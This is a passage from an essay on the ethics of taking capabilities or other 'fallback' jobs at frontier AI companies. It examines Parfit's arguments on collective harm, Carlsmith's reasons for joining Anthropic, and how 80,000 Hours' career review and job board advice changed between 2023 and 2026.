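An engineer might reply that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this kind of reasoning was a serious mistake, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he gives the example of a nuclear engineer. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. If each of a reactor's many parts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster every day, a disaster will come fairly soon. In the earlier illustration, a single researcher raised the chance of extinction by about eight in a million.

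Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. He concludes that each torturer still acts very wrongly, because each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

Thousands of engineers who each speed up AI by a few hours could likewise do great harm together. But the torturers only cause pain, while AI engineers also make useful products and may go on to make AI safer. The example shows that an engineer's work isn't excused by how little it contributes to the harm, but it might be excused by these benefits.

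Parfit also discusses cases in which the harm would have happened anyway. Two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim. Both act wrongly, even though neither changes the outcome. In another case, a man has drunk poison and will die in pain within minutes. A bystander can save a second person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately. Parfit thinks the bystander should save the second person, because the poisoned man is about to die regardless.

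The bystander does good without making anything worse, because the poisoned man was already going to die. A fallback applicant hopes to be in the same position, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe is still undecided and depends partly on how many more people agree to build it.

Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In his rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) says that we never need to appeal to what people do together, and that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what others are likely to do. An applicant who accepts this can give replaceability as much weight as the evidence supports. Since nobody can be sure that an equally good engineer would have taken the job, some expected harm remains.

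### If every worried person took the job

Many people who worry about AI read the same advice and reason in similar ways. If 500 of them took fallback jobs, they would do more harm and more good than one person would. If both grew in proportion, the good would outweigh the harm for 500 people only if it did for one.

If many people took this fallback, the harm and the later good probably wouldn't grow in proportion. A company can replace one engineer who turns down a job much more easily than 500. Safety teams also have few openings, so each person's chance of a transfer falls as more colleagues apply. Both effects make the fallback worse as a general policy than as one person's choice. But 500 worried employees could put much more pressure on management than one.

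Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey wants "all the conscientious people" to refuse capabilities work until there is a better plan for alignment. Such a refusal might also make politicians and investors take the danger more seriously, since skilled engineers would be turning down very high salaries because of it.

A graduate who quietly joins a bank instead of an AI company avoids doing harm but probably sends almost no signal to others. Williams doubts that George's choice would set a precedent, because few people would know about it and most would already have made up their minds. 80,000 Hours similarly expects the signal from a job to matter most when the choice is unusual and the person has a large network or public platform.

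Parfit's draft includes a simple case from the philosopher Donald Regan that shows why a boycott is hard to start. Two people each choose between two actions. The result is best if both choose the second, next best if both choose the first, and bad if they choose differently. Suppose the first action is taking a capabilities job and the second is refusing one. If each person expects the other to take the job, each does best by taking it too, even though it would be better if both refused.

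Engineers can solve the problem by making an agreement. Parfit describes people who each promise to act if everyone else makes the same promise, but notes that large groups rarely achieve unanimity. Engineers could set a lower bar, such as promising to refuse capabilities jobs once 500 others have signed. The companies could still hire people who aren't worried, or give more of the work to AI agents. They would also lose some of the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision. But Expert 3's boycott covers only capabilities work, so most safety staff could stay.

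### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he had worked for nearly seven years and had led a team that studied AI risk. He joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. Although the job was not a fallback, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision and discusses at length whether someone may work for a company they consider dangerous.

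Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He says no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that its medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable reason to try to build it is that someone else may build it anyway. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or its rivals to continue.

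He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. It can study the most powerful models, publish evidence of danger, and support regulation with the credibility of an industry leader. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future. He admits that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do instead. He is also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing if doing so would cripple the business.

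He thinks a person can rightly work for a harmful institution if their own work does good, so his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being good for the world. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm unless their own work counteracts that effect. Even then, he accepts that the job might be wrong for reasons other than its results. He doesn't try to settle that question in general, but it seems right to him that people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, work on safety at Anthropic.

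This supports taking a safety role much more strongly than taking a capabilities or product job as a fallback. A safety researcher's work is meant to reduce the danger from the first day, while a pretraining engineer strengthens what the company is already doing until they transfer to safety work, which may never happen.

Carlsmith also had advantages that a junior employee would probably lack. Before he joined, Anthropic agreed that he could write publicly without its approval, except about his work there, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. In his essay, he told a large audience how little of Anthropic's conduct he was endorsing by joining. When a commenter objected to his taking shares, he said he would accept them for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family, and would keep thinking about it.

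He also considers whether Anthropic should stop building AI because it would want every developer to stop. He replies that some developers plan to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice has no connection with theirs. That is a reasonable answer for a company facing reckless rivals, but it works less well for an engineer deciding whether to join a boycott, because many other worried engineers reason in similar ways.

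Expert 5 agrees with Carlsmith that nobody has an adequate plan but draws a much stricter conclusion. Without such a plan, Expert 5 says, it isn't acceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being" to publish capabilities advances or attract more people and money to the field. Expert 5 also warns job seekers against "paper-thin excuses" about distant benefits to alignment. Bengio later took an even stricter position, appealing to safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies, including those in safety roles.

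Hubinger said in 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, so the dispute remains relevant. Carlsmith judges each person's work separately, while Expert 5 thinks nobody should add to the danger until there is a plan. Carlsmith's approach is more convincing for safety research, because that research may produce a plan. But it makes it easy for any applicant to claim to be an exception.

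The two views lead to similar conclusions about most fallback jobs. On the illustrative figures, a pretraining engineer with a 5% chance of transferring to a safety team would only break even over ten years, so the job would be hard to defend on either view. If the engineer had a written offer to join a safety team in six months, Carlsmith's reasoning could support taking the job, but Expert 5 would probably still oppose it.

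## How career advisers changed their guidance

Advice about jobs at frontier AI companies can matter more than any one reader's choice, because hundreds of people may follow it. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its main advice on these companies is a career review, which it published in June 2023 and heavily revised in August 2024. Both versions give the same overall recommendation, "it's complicated", but they would lead many readers to different decisions.

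### The 2023 review

In the first version, 80,000 Hours thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, because it left less time to prepare. But it also thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could even help. The same text was still online in May 2024 as 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, and it gives four reasons why faster progress might be good:

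- People have a poor record of predicting which research will later help safety, so some capabilities work may turn out to be useful.
- If the current leaders move quickly, less careful companies have less chance to enter the race.
- A lot of work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous, and people can then use those models to reduce risk.
- Slower progress now could leave a hardware overhang, and so more abrupt progress later.

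The review was also very positive about the career capital these jobs offered. 80,000 Hours thought that early in a career, what a person learned would probably be the job's biggest effect, and that it generally mattered more than the direct impact of the work. It also thought a beginner would probably have little impact, "whether for good or for bad".

This comes close to endorsing the fallback, but the review didn't compare the harm with the expected benefit. The harm a junior employee does may well be small compared with what a whole career could achieve, but it starts in the first months, while the safety work may never happen. If someone has only a 5% chance of moving into safety, the expected benefit is small too.

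80,000 Hours did advise readers not to make the training of very large models more efficient unless they "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good. It also thought jobs in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were somewhat likely to be harmful. These warnings came late in the review, among tips for reducing the downsides, so a reader could easily miss them and remember the reassurance about junior roles.

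### The 2024 revision

80,000 Hours announced the new version on 30 August 2024. It had decided to make an update that May because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about people working at frontier companies. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should work at them. The events it describes mostly involved OpenAI: the failed attempt to remove Altman, the broken promise of computing power for safety research, and the exit agreements.

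The main change is that far more jobs now come with a warning. 80,000 Hours now says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly make the company more successful and speed up AI. It recommends avoiding all of these jobs unless the reader trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about it. In 2023 it applied the same test to a short list of jobs, but the test now covers nearly everything except work on reducing risk.

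| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | It's complicated | It's complicated |
| Typical capabilities role | Often harmless, especially for juniors | Mainly speeds up AI |
| Jobs to avoid without strong trust in the company | Training efficiency, hardware, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | Nearly all non-safety jobs, including design, HR and operations |
| Career capital | Among the best; generally matters more than direct impact early on | Among the best; can matter more than direct impact early on |
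| Replaceability | Not discussed | A weak excuse |
| Companies | Three leaders "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific concerns about OpenAI |

The 2023 version of the review included no warning against working as an operations manager at a frontier AI company. A year later, 80,000 Hours advised against taking that job unless the company was exceptionally trustworthy. Its advice to engineers who make training cheaper was the same in both versions.

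OpenAI's conduct can't explain all of this. It is a good reason to distrust OpenAI, but it has little bearing on whether an operations job at Anthropic speeds up AI, and any such effect was just as large in June 2023. So 80,000 Hours seems to have changed its mind about the jobs as well as the companies, though it doesn't explain exactly why. The new version draws on three surveys of experts, up from two in the old one, but 80,000 Hours links only to the first survey's results, so readers can't tell whether the experts had also become more worried.

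It also dropped two of its four reasons for thinking that faster progress might help: that predictions of which research will be useful have a poor record, and that making models more useful is harmless. Those two best supported taking an ordinary capabilities job at any company that made an offer. It kept the reasons based on hardware overhang and on having a careful company in the lead.

#### A note about the fallback

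80,000 Hours discusses the fallback most directly in a note at the end of the 2024 version. It asks whether it can ever be good to take a job that is "a bit harmful for a while" to do more good over a whole career. It presents the case for this by quoting Expert 8 from its anonymous survey, who thought one more researcher would hardly speed up the field.

80,000 Hours is wary of the argument for taking these jobs to build career capital, because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends trying hard to build the same career capital somewhere else. But it thinks calling the argument always wrong would be too dogmatic, and it says it has no final guidance. In 2023 it had guessed that it was right to recommend such jobs sometimes, but by 2024 it expected readers to look for an alternative first.

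That is sensible advice, and for an engineer it suggests an ordinary software job. But few readers are likely to find the note. The main text describes the career capital at frontier companies as possibly "a very big deal", and the warning about taking a harmful job to get it is in the note to that passage.

### After 2024

In September 2026, the review still gave the 2024 verdict. 80,000 Hours had made small changes, such as adding the later stages of the legal fight over OpenAI's structure and a link to Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic. But it still named the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and still expected post-training to matter less than scale, which reinforcement learning has since made doubtful.

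In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It said this was mainly because frontier companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It planned to publish almost nothing new on unrelated subjects, do more headhunting for AI jobs, and be more selective about listing other jobs.

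The review, though, still says the companies might succeed "in the next few decades". It also counts career capital as a benefit partly because people early in their careers have more time to use it, which is a much weaker reason if AGI might be four years away. A reader who accepts 80,000 Hours' newer view on timing should therefore give less weight to what it wrote in 2024 about the value of the training.

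In the 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours mentions jobs at AI companies once, as an example of work in which people can accidentally do a lot of harm. It says that anyone in such a job needs to stay "steadfastly pointed" at having a positive impact. That is closer to the 2024 warning than to the reassurance of 2023.

It isn't clear how actively 80,000 Hours still promotes the review. In September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI career paths, including advocacy, grantmaking and AI hardware, but not working at a frontier company. The review stayed online, though, and in June it was still in 80,000 Hours' archive of writing on AI. The menu is weak evidence that 80,000 Hours changed its mind, because other paths on it already cover safety researchers and security staff at frontier companies. The review is also mainly a guide to whether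 to take a job, so it wouldn't fit well in a list of careers.

### What the job board lists

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which can influence people who never read the review. In 2023 it faced two complaints about the board.

The first problem was that users couldn't tell jobs that reduce risk directly from jobs that mainly build career capital. One critic ran a Twitter poll in which 55% of about 140 voters said they hadn't known the board mixed the two and thought this was important. The voters were self-selected and may not have resembled the board's users. Staff replied that they couldn't score the two benefits separately, since nearly every job offers some of both. But they rewrote the board's explanations and planned to mark the organisations they thought most promising. By September 2023 the critic considered the problem mostly solved.

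In August 2026 the same critic again judged the board misleading. That month 80,000 Hours introduced its listings as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". In 2023 it had explained in the heading that some jobs were listed to build career capital. Users could still filter out "career development" jobs in 2026, but only if they opened the filters and knew what the label meant. Someone considering a fallback could therefore mistake a job they should treat as training for one that reduces risk from the first day.

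#### Whether to list frontier companies at all

The second complaint was about which companies appeared on the job board. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, describes a letter he had sent the staff nine months earlier about its OpenAI and Anthropic listings. He argued that OpenAI's push to build larger models had drawn Google and others into a race, that Anthropic now seemed to be on a similar path, and that the listings carried no warning for applicants. He also thought some of the jobs had little to do with safety and looked more like lobbying or engineering support.

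Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, answered in February 2024 that for some readers a job at one of these companies could be the best next step even if it wasn't a safety role, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. So 80,000 Hours was then knowingly advertising some fallback jobs. This was consistent with the 2023 review, since if junior roles mostly did no harm and taught people a great deal, there was good reason to advertise them.

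The policy didn't last. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raymond Arnold (writing as Raemon, July 2024) called OpenAI manipulative and reckless and asked 80,000 Hours to stop giving it free publicity. He would have liked the board to drop Anthropic too, but thought that case was less clear. He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill and a thorough knowledge of the company's history, which a public job board can't select for.

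Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed with much of the criticism of OpenAI but not with its conclusion. Barnes had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and the job board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. It kept the security jobs because even a reckless company wants to prevent theft of its models, and everyone else benefits if it succeeds.

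Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if a company labelled a capabilities job "alignment". He gave a 60% chance that one OpenAI alignment post was really capabilities work. Barnes preferred to judge whole teams by their stated purpose, and would count it against a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its goals to give safety less weight. These tests are useful because outsiders can check them, but they are slow. Someone who joined a mislabelled team might spend most of a year there before the job board reacted.

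Another participant questioned the value of the listings even if the jobs were good. The participant argued that OpenAI is so famous that anyone likely to do excellent safety work there would hear about its vacancies anyway, so a listing would mostly affect undecided people, by making the job look approved. In response, 80,000 Hours reworded its notes about the company to sound less like an endorsement.

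#### The policy today

Barnes later told a critic more plainly that the board doesn't post capabilities roles at frontier companies. Barnes also said that 80,000 Hours wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a careful person would do less damage in it than somebody else, or a job in which a person could only do good by working badly. This rules out George's best reason for joining the weapons laboratory, at least as advice to strangers.

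This rule is stricter than the review. 80,000 Hours won't advertise capabilities roles, but it doesn't say that taking one is always wrong, and an individual reader may still conclude that one is worth taking. The difference makes sense because 80,000 Hours can explain the risks over several thousand words in a review, whereas a job board user may see only a title and a salary.

Readers can't easily learn about the rule from the board itself. In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours says that it endorses the job, not the organisation. It repeats its advice against directly harmful jobs, but says that some less harmful jobs at harmful organisations can be worth taking to gain skills, if they are significantly better than the person's other options. The FAQ doesn't mention capabilities roles.

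It also tells users to treat a job's absence from the board as "a neutral signal", since staff can't find and check every good vacancy. That is right for a job at a charity the staff have never heard of, but misleading for a pretraining job at OpenAI, because they know about the company and leave such jobs out on purpose. The rule, as Barnes stated it, doesn't cover product roles, so the absence of a sales job is harder to interpret.

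A listing is also weaker evidence than "handpicked" suggests. Staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of each vacancy if they already know the organisation and the type of job. That may be long enough to recognise a security job, but it is probably too short to find out whether the company will use an evaluation engineer's tests to train its next model, so the applicant still has to ask.

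### What Todd advises now

Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours for about ten years, published a rewritten version of its book in May 2026. When The Cognitive Revolution asked him that month about working at frontier companies, he too began with "it's complicated". He spoke mostly about safety research, which he thinks people can do very well inside the companies and also outside them, as Redwood Research has shown.

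Todd's other points apply to every kind of job. He thinks much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Those who expect one, and think alignment research has little hope of preventing it, see an indefinite pause as the only way out, which a job at an AI company doesn't help bring about. People who think that AI is coming anyway and that humanity will probably survive it are much keener on working at the companies to improve the odds. Todd wouldn't entirely rule out joining a more safety-conscious company simply to help it win.

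The more hopeful view, that humanity has a good chance, doesn't by itself justify taking such a job as a fallback. The person's own work also has to improve that chance, and two years of making models stronger doesn't obviously do so unless the company would use its lead carefully or the person would move to safety work.

Todd is also suspicious of the conclusion that your most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well, because it is very convenient. He wants anyone who reaches it to have a concrete strategy and to know why that strategy wouldn't work somewhere else.

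By his definition, many fallback plans, such as "I'll learn a lot and then see what comes up," would not count as strategies. A better plan might be to spend 18 months on the team that runs a company's training jobs, because a particular safety team needs people who know that system, and to apply to the safety team by a fixed date. Before accepting the job, the applicant could ask a member of the safety team whether the plan is realistic.

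Todd's advice on choosing a company is harder to apply to a fallback. He thinks that most people can't work for long at a company whose mission they reject, and that those who try tend to leave after a couple of years. He also warns that people become more like their colleagues, so he recommends choosing a company with the right culture. Someone who plans to stay for only two years might not mind the first problem, that they are likely to leave early. But someone who avoids it by joining a company they already admire has less reason to resist when its views start to replace their own.

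He suggests judging a company by particular decisions, such as whether its leaders kept a promise when doing so hurt the company, and by what people who know the leaders well think of their character. He considers much of the usual reasoning shallow, because people go by whether a company makes a good impression. His advice is more useful than the review's instruction to "feel awesome" about a company, which doesn't say what should produce that feeling.

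Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, advised on his blog Cold Takes against settling for an AI job that is a mediocre fit. His advice is also a reason to avoid many fallback jobs. An engineer following it who would excel at a hospital software company but be average on a pretraining team would choose the hospital company.

### Advisers who say no

Joe Rogero says that several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier AI company, and that he always tells them no. He believes that these companies' main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer, that none of them is on course to make it safe, and that helping them is likely to be one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. His advice extends to safety researchers, because he thinks most of their work at these companies either makes further scaling possible or gives the company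 an excuse for it.

Rogero answers the career-capital argument with a point that 80,000 Hours doesn't consider. He used to accept that a frontier company was the best place to learn machine learning, until a colleague pointed out how high the hiring bar was. He now argues that anyone who can get a research job there is probably already good enough to do valuable research elsewhere. He also thinks the companies are poor places to learn, with chaotic teams, high staff turnover and little mentoring. 80,000 Hours takes nearly the opposite view, that people learn a huge amount in any high-performing team.

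The point about the hiring bar is strong for experienced researchers but weaker for the people most likely to want a fallback. A safety organisation may lack the money or supervisors to take on someone who can do good research. The point also doesn't cover product and operations jobs, where an applicant may be excellent at the work and know very little about AI safety. Neither side offers data on which environment teaches more, and the answer surely differs between teams.

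Rogero is also sceptical about influence from inside. He expects the companies to keep their most sensitive information among senior staff, so a newcomer who joined to raise the alarm might never see a reason to. Someone who did would probably get only one chance to speak before the company moved them away from sensitive work, so they would be tempted to wait for better evidence until it was too late. This fits the earlier finding that most junior staff have little to report, though Coxon's warning did not require secret documents.

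Rogero's alternatives are mostly in policy and technical governance, where he thinks the work is most urgent and neglected. He suggests organisations that prepare proposals for governments and, for people who want to use machine learning skills, independent evaluators and research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. People considering a fallback have often already applied to employers like these. His "no" leaves open what people who can't get in should do in the meantime, though an ordinary software job would be consistent with it.

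Ellen also rejects safety roles at these companies, so neither he nor Rogero accepts the usual compromise of avoiding capabilities work but welcoming safety work. Bengio's October 2026 appeal comes close to their position, but he concedes that safety staff who leave would give up access and resources they can't easily find elsewhere.

That concession matters a great deal to a safety researcher who needs the newest models for experiments. It hardly supports taking a fallback job, because an engineer who uses the same access to build a stronger model isn't doing safety work. Anyone who finds Bengio's appeal even partly convincing as advice to safety staff has a stronger reason to turn down a capabilities role, because that role's only link to safety is a later move into safety work.

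Todd gave the main argument against a general departure five months before Bengio's appeal. He finds the idea of nobody at the leading companies worrying about safety "pretty scary", and would ideally like each company to have some people who do. He would also like other people to build support for an international pause, because he is unsure which approach will work. Shlegeris's argument for having ten concerned people inside a careless company also weighs against a general departure.

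These arguments apply to people who use their position to reduce risk. They can justify safety staff staying in their jobs, and perhaps a senior engineer staying to protect the safety team's work, but they don't show that the companies need more salespeople who worry about AI risk. A company could keep all of its safety staff even if nobody took its capabilities or product jobs as a fallback.

### Whether advisers are too close to the companies

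People who distrust this advice sometimes point to its source. 80,000 Hours draws its values from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. He criticizes the movement as a whole, but if he is right, its closeness to AI companies would do some of the most harm through careers advice, because that advice affects whom the companies can hire.

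80,000 Hours discloses some of the ties in a note to the review, next to a link to an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. It reports that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that he is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the older version's note on the same article, 80,000 Hours mentioned the funding but not the marriage or the shares.

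People also move between these organisations. Carlsmith went from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, and the review now recommends his essay about the move. 80,000 Hours thanks Rohin Shah, who helps lead safety work at Google DeepMind, among others for comments on the review. None of this is improper, and it makes sense to consult people who know these companies when writing about them. But an adviser whose friends, reviewers and funders have links to an industry may find it harder to tell readers to avoid it. In the experiments on taking sides, people favoured their own side even when they had nothing to gain.

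The best evidence in 80,000 Hours' defence is how its advice changed between 2023 and 2024, from calling many capabilities roles harmless to warning readers off nearly every non-safety job. It also cut its OpenAI listings and stopped advertising capabilities roles at any frontier company. An organisation that mainly wanted to supply the industry with staff would be unlikely to have done this. The review also links to arguments for pausing AI development.

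The review's treatment of Anthropic is harder to assess. Its sharpest criticism is of OpenAI, while the family tie is mainly to Anthropic. One innocent explanation is that the events behind the 2024 revision mostly happened at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also relies on an outside scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which rated Anthropic highest of the frontier companies for avoiding extreme risks. But the review has no comparable list of concerns about Anthropic, and much has happened there since 2024. If 80,000 Hours revised the review again and examined Anthropic's record in 2026 as closely as it examined OpenAI's in 2024, readers could judge much better whether the ties affect its judgement.

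Advisers with no ties to the companies aren't necessarily neutral either. People who think building AI is indefensible won't take the companies' money or marry into their leadership, so the advisers with the fewest connections tend to be those who had already decided against the industry. Rogero and Ellen have no obvious financial reason to discourage applicants, but someone who always gives the same answer isn't weighing the details of a particular offer. They are most useful to applicants for raising objections that an adviser friendlier to the companies may have stopped noticing.
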